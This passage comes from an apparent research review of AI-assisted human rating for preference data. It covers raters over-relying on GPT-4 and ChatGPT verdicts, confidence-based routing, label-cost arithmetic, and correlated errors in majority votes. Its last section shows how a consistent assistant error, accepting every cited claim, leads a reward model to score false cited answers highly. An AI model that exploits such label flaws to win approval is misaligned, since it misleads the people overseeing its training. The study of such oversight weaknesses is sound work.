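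Raters using an AI can also be more accurate than either the AI or unaided humans without checking anything. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and would guess on the rest, getting 65% right alone. The AI is right 75% of the time, whether or not the rater knows the answer. If the rater answers the familiar questions and copies the AI on the others, they will get 82.5% right, but they will copy every error the AI makes on the unfamiliar questions.

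*Confirmation bias* suggests that something like this happened in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered difficult questions after talking to a language model. On the general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. But harder questions may have led to longer conversations, and the pattern didn't appear on the questions about long stories, the part of the experiment that Fok and Weld count in favour of their theory.

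### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Even raters who make an effort can end up following the assistant. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each of two possible answers was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, or about 16 hours per person across all the questions, and gave a last estimate.

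GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants finished at 74%, or 73% if they also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In both groups, people's confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose when they saw the answers and again after the research. The research helped somewhat, since people moved further towards right answers than towards wrong ones. But many took not finding a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who couldn't work out a legal question wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

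The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. That may be part of the explanation, but an unbiased person could behave in much the same way. Suppose GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research would expose 40% of its wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. A person who finds no contradiction should then raise their confidence from 75% to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or about 83%. This is correct on average, but it also makes the person more confident in the wrong answers the research missed.

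If the problem is that people can't find the contradiction, then better searches should help more than reminders to keep an open mind. The list of research questions was an attempt to improve searches, but it wasn't very good. GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the suggestions for checking them. For the twelve questions it got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

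### Remedies and their costs

Telling raters that the assistant makes mistakes takes almost no effort. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* knew it made mistakes, and DeepMind's raters saw warnings that the evidence might be unreliable or incomplete, yet both groups often followed wrong answers. Everyone in these experiments received the warning, so the results can't show whether people would have done worse without it. A general warning also doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, so a rater who takes it seriously has to check them all or will reject some that are right.

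Another approach is to make raters think before they see the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", measures such as making people wait for the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so some over-reliance was replaced with under-reliance. They also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If such a measure raised accuracy by 10 percentage points when the assistant was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the assistant was right, it would improve overall accuracy only if the assistant was right less than two-thirds of the time.

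If raters research a claim properly before they see the assistant's verdict, the assistant saves them no time. Recording a quick first impression takes seconds but may not protect them much from the assistant's mistakes. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* recorded an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer and still moved towards its mistakes. On specialised questions, their first estimates were often little more than guesses, so they had few reasons of their own to weigh against the model's answer.

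Showing arguments for both sides removed much of the benefit raters got from right answers in the ChatGPT experiment, and a preliminary experiment in *Confirmation bias* was no more encouraging. In it, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking freely with GPT-3.5. Those who also saw an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so copying its answers would have worked at least as well as reading both arguments.

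Showing raters the assistant's evidence without its verdict has had the best results so far, but it also leads to some under-reliance. When DeepMind's assistant was right, raters who saw only its evidence still answered wrongly 20.7% of the time, compared with 14% for those who also saw its reasoning and verdicts. The evidence-only raters also took longer than unaided raters. Shi and colleagues consider evidence without a verdict a promising next step, but they didn't test it.

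Their subtasks show that hiding only the final answer isn't enough. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain film producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only the subtasks, some of them already filled in. Each of the three raters started from a different filled-in name and birth year and arrived at a different wrong director. An intermediate answer can mislead a rater just as a verdict can, so an evidence-only display has to leave out both.

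Hiring or training better raters may also help. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judge eight news items before and after they saw a rating from a simulated AI system. The researchers deliberately made the system wrong about two items. Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while the journalists' barely changed, from 88% to 89%. On the two items with wrong ratings, the journalists followed the system much less than the crowdworkers did.

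This is weak evidence because it comes from only two such items and 27 journalists, and it concerns people who already had the expertise. The journalists may have resisted because they knew more about the news, trusted the system less, or had learned from their work to check sources. A short course might not change raters in any of these ways. Experts probably also cost more per hour, and the system hardly improved the journalists' accuracy.

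Effective training also raises the break-even point, which fits the drop in accuracy among DeepMind's practised raters when they saw the assistant's full output. A developer who trains raters may therefore have to stop showing them verdicts that helped them when they were new.

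## Sending only some items to assisted raters

A developer with an accurate assistant doesn't have to show raters every item. It can use routing, which means deciding for each item whether to use the AI's judgement or a human's. If the developer can tell where the AI is likely to be wrong, it can pay raters to spend minutes checking those items and accept the AI's judgement on the rest.

### How a confidence threshold works

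Jain and colleagues routed sentences by the fact-checker's confidence:

1. The AI gives every sentence a verdict and a confidence figure, the share of its valid runs that reached that verdict.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, here 0.62, the AI's verdict becomes the label and nobody looks at the sentence.
3. If the confidence is at or below the threshold, several people rate the sentence, with or without assistance. Their most common rating becomes the label, and a tie counts as "Inaccurate".

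For example, if only 20 of 33 valid runs agree, the confidence is 61% and the sentence goes to people.

Shi and colleagues set out what any such rule has to achieve. In simplified notation, the accuracy of the combined labels is

$$a + c - d$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy on all items, $c$ is the share of items on which people replace a wrong AI judgement with a right one, and $d$ is the share on which they replace a right judgement with a wrong one. Raters can therefore be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve the labels, as long as they are more accurate on the items they receive. Raising the threshold gives them more items, but the AI is usually right about the extra ones, so $d$ eventually catches up with $c$. In the DeepMind data, routing to unaided people stopped beating the AI alone at a threshold of about 0.74.

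### Combined accuracy on 1,918 sentences

At a threshold of 0.62, only 280 sentences went to people, about 15% of the total.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Unaided people, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing to unaided people | 89.3% |
| Routing to people with evidence | 91.3% |

(An appendix gives 84.7% for the unaided majority, which is still below the AI.)

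The AI judged roughly 169 of the 280 sentences correctly, compared with 200 for the majority vote of unaided people and 237 for the majority vote of people with evidence. Both improvements over the AI alone were statistically significant. Even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%, because the AI also made about 125 errors on sentences that nobody reviewed.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so its performance may partly reflect chance features of those sentences. The effect is probably small, since neighbouring thresholds also worked and the best ones in a later wave of ratings fell between 0.62 and 0.72. But that wave reused the same sentences and AI confidence scores, so it doesn't show that the threshold would work on new material.

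The two-point gain from evidence is less certain. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while the ratings with evidence came from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part, so the comparison can't separate the effect of evidence from the effect of practice.

The later wave gives a fairer comparison because all four groups came from the same pool of practised raters. Routing to unaided raters reached 90.3%, and routing to raters shown evidence reached 90.5%, a difference of about four sentences. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts gave 89.3%, and adding its confidence figure gave 88.9%. This wave averaged about 3.6 ratings per sentence, down from 5.5 in the first round, which may have weakened the majority votes.

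Routing worked much better than assistance did. The practised raters' unaided majority was right about 85.8% of all sentences, still below the AI's 87.7%, but using these raters only where the AI was unsure was more accurate than either alone. Most of the gain remained with just one practised, unaided rating per routed sentence, which gave 89.7% accuracy.

### Showing people a prediction

A larger experiment also found that routing helps and that assistance adds little to it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people on Prolific to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database built from Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, but no reasons or quotations. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned after each statement whether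 it was true.

The researchers adjusted GPT-4o's estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with a probability of 70% were true. They then estimated $V(x)$, the chance that a person who sees the probability $x$ classifies the statement correctly. Accepting the AI's judgement is right with probability $x$ if it classifies the statement as true and $1-x$ if it classifies it as false. A person should therefore decide only when

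$$V(x) > \max(x,\,1-x)$$

At $x = 0.5$ the AI's judgement is no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. People did better than the AI when $x$ was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, copying the AI would have made them more accurate. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when $x$ was 0.5.

Raters in this experiment relied too little on the AI, whereas those who read written explanations in earlier experiments often relied on it too much. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the under-reliance mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. A bare number may also be less persuasive than a paragraph of reasoning. In either case, the remedy is to use the AI's judgement alone for statements on which it is confident.

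From these estimates, the researchers calculated how different arrangements would perform:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI predictions | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's predictions | 73.5% |
| Routing, without predictions for the people | 74.8% |
| Routing, with predictions for the people | 75.1% |

They then tested five arrangements on new participants, including both kinds of routing. Accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the calculated figure in all five, and the two kinds of routing did not differ significantly. Because the researchers fixed the rules before this test, their result avoids the main weakness of DeepMind's threshold.

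Predictions added so little because routing had already removed the useful ones. Raters received only statements to which the AI assigned a probability near one half. Knowing that a statement has a 45% or a 60% chance of being true doesn't help much in deciding whether it is true, and $V(x)$ was nearly flat across this range.

Evidence doesn't necessarily lose its value in the same way, because a rater may still be able to settle the question using passages that leave the AI undecided. The DeepMind results partly support this explanation. On the difficult sentences, less practised raters did significantly better with evidence than with a verdict and a confidence figure, the display closest to the one Agarwal and colleagues used.

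But the difference between predictions and evidence can't be the whole explanation, because evidence also added almost nothing for DeepMind's practised raters. Someone who can already find the right passage gains little from being given it. Participants in the GPT-4o experiment said they had used outside sources for 64% of the statements, so many of them were already looking for evidence themselves. Evidence probably helps most when the AI has found useful material that the rater would have struggled to find, but has drawn no firm conclusion from it.

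People can also add less as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best rule would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. It also covers statements that Wikipedia can settle, so people might have more to add on harder claims.

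### Confident errors that never reach a person

Shi and colleagues tested routing on their eight datasets, where the potential gain looked much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the items, and committees of unaided people were right on 62.5%. On 12.7% of all items, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect router, which would always pick a correct answer when either source had one, would therefore reach 78.0%.

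Real routers achieved very little of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, adjustments to those measures, and pairings of people with models. Even when they chose for each combination the routing policy that did best on the test items, results averaged 0.3 percentage points below those from using the better of the two sources alone.

That is a demanding baseline, because a developer may not know in advance whether people or the AI will do better on a new dataset. Across all test items, the best router that combined Sonnet with unaided people was right 68.0% of the time, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone. It gained about one of the 12 points that a perfect router would have gained. It did better on the factual search questions, raising accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%, but a developer could have gained more there by switching to Gemini 3 Flash, which scored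 89.2% alone, than by adding people.

Confidence is a poor guide to which items need a human check when a model makes the same mistake every time. One measure of confidence in this study was how many of a model's five answers to a question agreed. If all five wrongly give the canal's opening year as 1859, the model appears certain and the item never reaches a person.

Some of the clearest examples were tasks where the judge decided whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction. Human committees correctly refused some instructions that the models accepted. One router compared agreement among the model's answers with agreement among the committee members, and chose the AI's answer if they tied. It therefore blocked 39 human corrections of unanimous but wrong answers from Sonnet, and 18 from Gemini.

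Routing by confidence depends on whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use that figure to find the errors. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance.

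With signals this weak, a router can easily end up using few or no human answers. A threshold fitted to Gemini's confidence kept the AI's answer on 98% of the test questions and made only 15 of the 418 available human corrections. A version that used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, chose the AI every time. Routers that used human answers more often made more of these corrections, but they also replaced more right AI answers with wrong human ones.

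Assistance can make the problem worse. Seeing an AI's suggestions helped raters on items the AI got right, but routing removed most of that benefit because the router already used the AI's answer on 60–70% of items. On items the AI got wrong, the combined answers were still 7.2 points less accurate when raters had seen candidate answers than when they had worked unaided. With subtasks, the combined answers were 1.7 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters with subtasks also reported more confidence, so the router chose their answers more often. In a routed system, a rater is useful mainly for disagreeing with the AI when it is wrong, and these forms of assistance made that less likely.

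### Which preference pairs need a person

One of the eight datasets consisted of preference pairs. On its 412 test pairs, Sonnet agreed with the original user's choice 53.4% of the time, compared with 46.1% for unaided committees. No router that combined Sonnet with people, assisted or not, did better than Sonnet alone.

A perfect router would have reached 70.4%, but this doesn't mean that people and Sonnet had complementary knowledge. If two judges each choose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least one will be right 75% of the time, so a perfect router would score 75%.

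Shi and colleagues found a possible pattern in the disagreements. People were right 42 times and Sonnet 25 times when the two replies were nearly identical, while Sonnet was right 75 times and people 28 times on the other pairs. This suggests sending people the pairs that differ only slightly. But the researchers found the pattern by looking through the results, and the raters hadn't seen the earlier conversation that shaped the user's choice, so the pattern needs a new test.

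Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, chose pairs by their expected effect on training. They built a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of human and AI labels, then used the predictions to select a mix. Reward models trained on the selected mixes did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

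This approach is closer to what a developer wants, because correcting a label matters only if it changes the trained model. But it chooses between a human label and an AI label, and a human rater may still go by impression without checking the claims. It therefore doesn't identify which pairs are worth paying to fact-check.

A router for fact-checking would also need to account for whether a doubtful claim could change the preference. Suppose the checker reports high confidence that Answer A has the wrong opening date for the canal but low confidence about whether the opening ceremony was "dazzling". If the developer's rule is that an answer with a false central fact always loses, and the checker also reports high confidence that Answer B's date is right, nobody needs to investigate the ceremony. If its confidence about A's date is low, the pair should go to a person. A threshold applied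 to each claim separately would send people claims that can't affect the label.

### Spending a fixed review budget

Developers often start with a fixed amount of human time rather than a confidence threshold. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels all the data and another estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then review a limited number of labels, concentrating on those the second model rates most likely to be wrong. OpenAI's critique model similarly flagged answers that raters had marked "flawless".

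The simplest way to spend the budget is to review the labels with the highest estimated chance of error. Another is to choose them at random, with each label's chance of review proportional to its estimated chance of error. If $B$ is the number of reviews the developer can afford and $e_i$ is the estimated chance that label $i$ is wrong, the chance of reviewing it is

$$\frac{B\,e_i}{\sum_j e_j}$$

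Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels and can pay for 1,000 reviews, and the estimated chances of error add up to 2,000. A label with an 80% chance of being wrong then has a 40% chance of review, and one with a 2% chance of being wrong has a 1% chance.

Lin and colleagues tested their approach on classifying images and short texts and on answering questions about images. On most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of models trained entirely on human labels, and human labeling cost up to 90% less. The best error estimates usually came from a different model than the one that wrote the labels, though models that checked their own labels were often nearly as good. Asking the checking model to reason step by step also helped.

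These savings may not carry over to factual preference pairs. Lin and colleagues treat human labels as correct, which is reasonable when a person only has to recognise a car in a photograph. Raters who check factual claims make many mistakes, so their review can change a correct label to a wrong one. The tests also didn't include preference pairs or people using an assistant.

Random selection partly addresses the problem of confident errors. In the example above, suppose 5,000 of the labels each have an estimated 2% chance of being wrong. People would review about 50 of them. They should find about one error if the estimates are right, but about five if a shared error has made a tenth of these labels wrong. Finding five would give the developer a reason to distrust the estimates. With a strict threshold, people would probably review none of these labels, so the developer wouldn't discover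 the problem. Lin and colleagues found that the method of selection made little difference to how efficiently reviews improved the labels, so random selection may sacrifice very little efficiency.

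## What a useful label costs with and without assistance

A developer can buy labels from raters who judge by impression, use an AI assistant, or research every claim that matters. These labels differ in price and accuracy. To compare them, the developer needs to know how many of the less accurate labels it takes to replace one of the more accurate ones.

### Converting accuracy into labels

Suppose two answers are close, so that raters who knew all the relevant facts would choose Answer A with probability ½ + δ, where δ is small. Real raters get the facts right with probability $p$. When they get them wrong, they make the opposite choice. The chance that a label favours A is then

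$$p\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)+(1-p)\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)=\tfrac12+(2p-1)\,\delta$$

Mistakes therefore shrink the tilt towards A by a factor of $2p-1$. They hardly change the random variation between labels, because a label on a close pair is about as unpredictable as a coin toss in any case. Detecting a tilt half as large against the same random variation takes four times as many labels, so the information in a label scales with $(2p-1)^2$. If one label costs $c$, the price of as much information as one error-free label contains is

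$$\frac{c}{(2p-1)^2}$$

At 60% accuracy, it takes 25 labels to match one error-free label. At 70% it takes about six, at 80% about three, and at 90% fewer than two. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% makes each label four times as informative, while raising it from 80% to 90% nearly doubles the information.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, found that the same quantity determines how many answers are needed for yes-or-no tasks done by online workers. They measured a crowd's quality by the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over its workers, where $p$ is a worker's chance of being right, and proved that the number of answers needed per task scales inversely with it. If every worker is right 75% of the time, the crowd's quality is 0.25. If half the workers are always right and the other half guess, average accuracy is still 75%, but the quality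 is 0.5, so each task needs about half as many answers. To get this benefit, the developer has to compare workers' answers, work out who is reliable and give those people more weight, because a plain majority vote counts the guessers equally.

The price formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently and are equally likely to make them on every pair, that each label costs the same, and that new pairs cost nothing. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) relaxes the assumption of equal difficulty by giving each task its own version of the $(2p-1)^2$ term, which approaches zero for tasks on which raters can do little better than guess.

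The formula also assumes that the pair is close, so it undervalues accurate labels when one answer is definitely better and the developer needs to know which. A single error-free label settles that question, while a majority of 25 raters who are each right 60% of the time would be wrong about 15% of the time.

### New pairs or repeated labels

A developer can ask several raters and take the majority instead of paying one rater to check. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied when collecting several labels per example is better than labelling new examples. They simulated raters by flipping a fixed share of the correct labels at random in 12 standard datasets, then trained models on the results.

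If three raters who are each right 70% of the time label an example, the majority label is right 78% of the time. By the formula, that majority label is worth about twice as much as a single label, but it costs three times as much. So if new examples are free, labelling each one once should be better than labelling fewer examples three times each.

On one dataset, Sheng and colleagues found that new examples helped more than repeated labels when raters were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples to start with. Repeated labels helped more when raters were right 60% of the time and there were already 100 examples. Repeated labels did better still when examples cost money. When an example cost three times as much as a label and raters were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

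Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when examples are cheap and workers are accurate enough. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that repeated labelling became more important as errors increased. In the *ActiveLab* (2023) experiments, repeated labelling appeared vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong.

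A model writes the preference pairs, so new ones are easy to produce, which favours labelling new pairs. But if raters judge pairs about as accurately as online workers judge single claims, more than 20% of their labels will be wrong, which favours repeated labels. None of these experiments involved training a reward model, so they don't establish the best balance between new pairs and repeated labels for preference data.

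### Explanations and passages at the same wage

Si and colleagues paid the people who read ChatGPT's explanations or Wikipedia passages at least $14 an hour. At that wage, the formula gives these prices, where one unit is the information in one error-free label:

| What raters saw | Accuracy | Minutes per claim | Units per label | Units per minute | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 1.01 | 0.23 | 0.23 | $1.02 |
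| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 2.53 | 0.21 | 0.08 | $2.79 |

Explanations seem to yield about 2.7 times as many useful labels for the same amount of rater time. Unaided raters, who were right 59% of the time, would have to spend less than nine seconds on each claim to match that rate.

These figures are for judgements about single claims, used here because nobody has published matching figures for preference labels. With or without an assistant, a preference rater also has to read two answers and weigh their other qualities. If that takes two minutes, the advantage of explanations falls from 2.7 times to about 1.6 times. It would fall further if raters often caught a false claim but still preferred the answer containing it.

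The same arithmetic shows how much an assistant can slow raters down and still be worth using. On DeepMind's difficult sentences, evidence-only assistance raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. That makes each label 1.8 times as informative, so evidence was worth showing if it lengthened the work by less than about 80%. For raters working for a bonus, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.4%, which lowers the limit to 40%. Evidence did not significantly improve the practised raters' accuracy, so any time they spent reading it probably made their labels more expensive.

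### Majorities that share a mistake

The comparison between explanations and passages assumes that raters make mistakes independently. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, only 35% of the people who read it answered correctly. Since $(2p-1)^2$ has the same value at 35% as at 65%, the formula counts these misled raters' labels as equally informative as labels from raters who are right 65% of the time, even though the misled raters' labels are usually wrong.

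The next table shows what would happen if a developer took the majority vote of several people who had all read the same explanation. It uses the rates from the experiment, in which the explanation was right for 78% of claims.

| Readers per claim | Majority right when the explanation is right | Majority right when the explanation is wrong | Overall | Overall if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
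| 1 | 87% | 35% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 95.4% | 28.2% | 80.6% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 23.5% | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| 11 | 99.9% | 14.9% | 81.2% | 96.9% |
| A very large number | 100% | 0% | 78.0% | 100% |

(The accuracy for one reader is slightly above the published 74%, probably because of rounding and because participants saw different claims.)

Adding more readers removes the scattered mistakes that people make when the explanation is right, but it also removes the scattered correct answers that they give when it is wrong. Overall accuracy therefore rises at first, then falls back towards ChatGPT's own accuracy of 78%, at which point the developer is paying many readers to reproduce ChatGPT's answers.

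This can reverse the cost comparison. People who read the passages were right 79% of the time on the claims ChatGPT got right and 54% on the ones it got wrong. By the same calculation, a majority of five of them would be right about 85.5% of the time. For the same rater time, a developer could hire 12 or 13 people to read the explanation, and their majority would be right about 81% of the time. Explanations are still better at three minutes of rater time per claim, which is enough for three readers of the explanation or slightly more than one reader of the passages. The two are about equal at seven or eight minutes, and passages are better beyond that.

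The table treats every wrong explanation as equally persuasive, which is unlikely. Suppose 35% of ChatGPT's wrong explanations contradict themselves so plainly that every reader notices, while the rest fool everyone. A majority vote among many readers would then be right on only those 35%, and overall accuracy would level off at about 86%. The passages have the same problem. An average of 54% could include many claims that most readers got wrong because the search missed a necessary sentence, so the 85.5% is probably too high.

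Real groups of raters are also less accurate than independent raters would be. When Jain and colleagues repeated their evidence-only condition, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the difficult sentences. Each sentence had about five ratings, though the number varied, and the majority was right 84.5% of the time. The predicted figure for five independent raters is about 90%. Three independent raters would have done equally well, so the developer paid for roughly two more ratings per sentence than independent raters would have required.

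The assistant may not have caused this shortfall, because the majority of unaided raters in the first round also fell short of the independent prediction. But an assistant adds to the shortfall when it gives every rater the same conclusion.

Research on repeated labelling has mostly set aside the problem of correlated errors. Sheng and colleagues say they expect real raters to make them, and *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) concedes this too, but uses a model in which errors diminish as people inspect a label again. Karger and colleagues assume that workers are, on average, right more often than not, and suggest that this could be justified by defining the true answer as whatever most of the crowd believes. That may be reasonable for a question of taste, but for a factual claim it would count any error shared by most of the crowd as correct.

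Shared errors also undermine the common practice of saving money by buying extra labels only where the first few disagree. Sheng and colleagues tested a version of this and found that, in the long run, it did worse than spreading labels evenly, because the extra labels kept going to the same few disputed examples and never to those where raters had agreed on the wrong answer. In the ChatGPT experiment, three readers of a wrong explanation would all give the wrong answer about 27% of the time, and a developer who trusted unanimous labels would never review those claims.

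### Running and building the assistant

The prices so far include only the raters' time. The automated checker SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer in 2024, or $0.38 for a pair. At $14 an hour, $0.38 pays for about 1.6 minutes of a rater's time, which is longer than people spent reading ChatGPT's explanation of a claim. Jain and colleagues don't give a price for their assistant, but running it 50 times on every sentence must have cost much more than running it once.

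An assistant also costs money to build. Jain and colleagues had to write a detailed tutorial for the fact-checkers who produced the model's training examples. They then had the same people compare pairs of fact-checks to train the reward model.

If building an assistant costs $F$ and it saves $s$ on each label, it pays for itself after $F/s$ labels. On the independent-error figures, getting the same information through explanations instead of passages saves about 41 cents per label, so an assistant that cost $200,000 to build would pay for itself after about 490,000 labels. The saving might not last that long, since DeepMind's evidence stopped helping raters once they had more practice. A developer can avoid most of the building cost by using an existing model, as Si and colleagues did with ChatGPT, but then has less control over what the assistant shows.

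### Training and checking the raters

Training people can cost more than paying them to label. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), people corrected video captions drafted by a model. New annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy, and the researchers call this training their largest single cost. Of about 600 applicants, roughly 50 passed all the exams, 30 scored above 90%, and 20 went on to correct captions. About eight of those 20 became reviewers.

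Suppose a rater trains full-time for three months, or about 500 hours, and then works for 1,000 hours. Training adds 50% to the wage cost of each hour of useful work, before counting applicants who fail. If the rater stays for 5,000 hours, it adds only 10%. Checking everyday facts probably takes less training than describing camera movements, so these figures are likely to be high for preference rating. Still, a developer who expects raters to leave soon should be reluctant to pay for long training.

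The captioning project also paid reviewers to check the work. For each set of ten videos, an annotator earned $30, plus $5 for high accuracy or minus up to $15 for low accuracy. The reviewer earned $15 if the annotator had done well and up to $35 if not. The two payments add up to $50 at every level of accuracy, so poor work shifted pay from the annotator to the reviewer who had to correct it, without raising the total. Even when the annotator did well and earned $35, paying the reviewer raised the project's cost by 43%.

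A reviewer who sees the same assistant as the raters can miss the same mistakes, so a developer also needs reference labels from people who don't see it. Measuring over-reliance takes many of these labels, because raters can only over-rely on the assistant when it is wrong. The developer needs about 385 items that the assistant gets wrong to estimate raters' accuracy on such items to within 5 percentage points. If the assistant is wrong 12% of the time, finding those 385 means auditing about 3,200 items. With three fact-checkers per item, as in the DeepMind study, and 2.4 minutes per check, the audit takes 384 hours. That costs about $5,400 at $14 an hour, and more at the wages of trained fact-checkers.

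A more accurate assistant requires a larger audit. If it is wrong only 2% of the time, the same precision takes about 19,000 items. Auditing only where the assistant has low confidence would take less work but would miss its confident mistakes. The developer would also have to repeat the audit after changing the assistant or after raters become more experienced.

### Pay for general and expert raters

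Checking a pair of short answers without help might take 14 minutes, which would cost about $3.30 at $14 an hour, the minimum that Si and colleagues paid. Five such labels on one pair would cost about $16. These figures cover only payments to raters, and a company that supplies raters would charge more.

The annotators in the captioning project had experience in fields such as film-making, motion design or recording games. Each video took about 15 minutes, so the base rate of $30 for ten videos comes to $12 an hour, or $14 with the full accuracy bonus. That is an academic project's rate for one specialised skill, and it is a poor guide to what a lawyer or a doctor would charge to check claims in their own field.

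The formula can still give the highest wage at which an expert is worth hiring. In the disinformation experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, unaided crowdworkers were right 73% of the time and journalists 88%, so a journalist's judgement was worth about 2.7 times as much as a crowdworker's. If they work equally quickly and a crowdworker earns $14 an hour, the developer could pay the journalist up to about $38. Crowdworkers who saw the AI system's ratings were right 82% of the time, which lowers the limit to about $20. But the journalists followed the system's wrong ratings much less often than the crowdworkers did, which makes them more valuable than the formula implies.

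A developer who wants better labels should probably expect more from spending money on better raters than on higher pay for the same raters. Karger and colleagues cite earlier research in which higher pay made online workers respond faster but not more accurately. DeepMind's bonus for correct answers also had little effect on overall accuracy.

### When to buy each kind of label

If raters' mistakes were independent, a developer would usually do best to collect many quick, unchecked labels. Suppose raters working on impression take one minute per pair and are right 65% of the time. An error-free label would be worth 11 of theirs, but if checking a pair takes 14 minutes, the developer could collect 14 quick labels in the same time. Real checks are also imperfect. DeepMind's practised raters were 82.7% accurate on single sentences, and a checked label with that accuracy would be worth fewer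 than five quick ones. Under these assumptions, checking would be worth the time only if impressions were little better than guesses, or if the developer needed the right answer on each particular pair.

Checking is more worthwhile when most raters make the same mistake, such as preferring a confident answer with a false date. Unchecked labels on such pairs aren't worth buying at any price, so the developer should pay for verified ones. To find which kinds of pairs are affected, the developer can have a small random sample fully checked and look for groups where raters' impressions are wrong more often than right.

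Explanations and verdicts are worth buying when the developer wants one quick label per pair and the assistant's accuracy is in the range where raters using it do better than both the assistant alone and their own unaided work. They are a poor choice when the developer plans to collect many labels for each pair, or when the assistant makes the same kind of mistake across many pairs. Evidence-only assistance suits raters who are new to fact-checking, provided it doesn't slow them down too much. For experienced raters, the developer could spend the money on more of their unaided time instead.

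Checking is wasted on pairs that don't depend on a factual claim. Suppose facts decide 30% of pairs, and checking raises accuracy on those from 59% to 74% while raters stay at 70% on the rest. Checking every pair yields about 1.5 times as much information per label, so it isn't worth doing if it doubles the time per label. If the developer can identify the 30% first, checking makes each of those labels about seven times as informative, so it is worth doing even if each one takes five times as long.

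## What assisted labels do to the trained model

Two sets of preference labels with the same number of mistakes can produce very different language models. Scattered mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, but a language model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake.

### An assistant that accepts every citation

Suppose a fact-checking assistant judges claims correctly when they have no citation but accepts every claim that has one. Raters use it to compare pairs in which one answer is true and the other false. One answer in ten carries a citation, and false answers are as likely to have one as true answers. When the assistant rejects an answer, raters usually choose the other. When it accepts both, they go by impression, and a citation makes a good impression. Their labels might look like this:

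| Pair | Share of pairs | How often raters choose the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer has a citation | 81% | 10% |
| Only the true answer has one | 9% | 4.5% |
| Only the false answer has one | 9% | 70% |
| Both answers have one | 1% | 50% |

Overall, 15.3% of the labels are wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fits these labels if it scores true uncited answers at 0, false uncited answers at −2.2, and all cited answers at 0.85.

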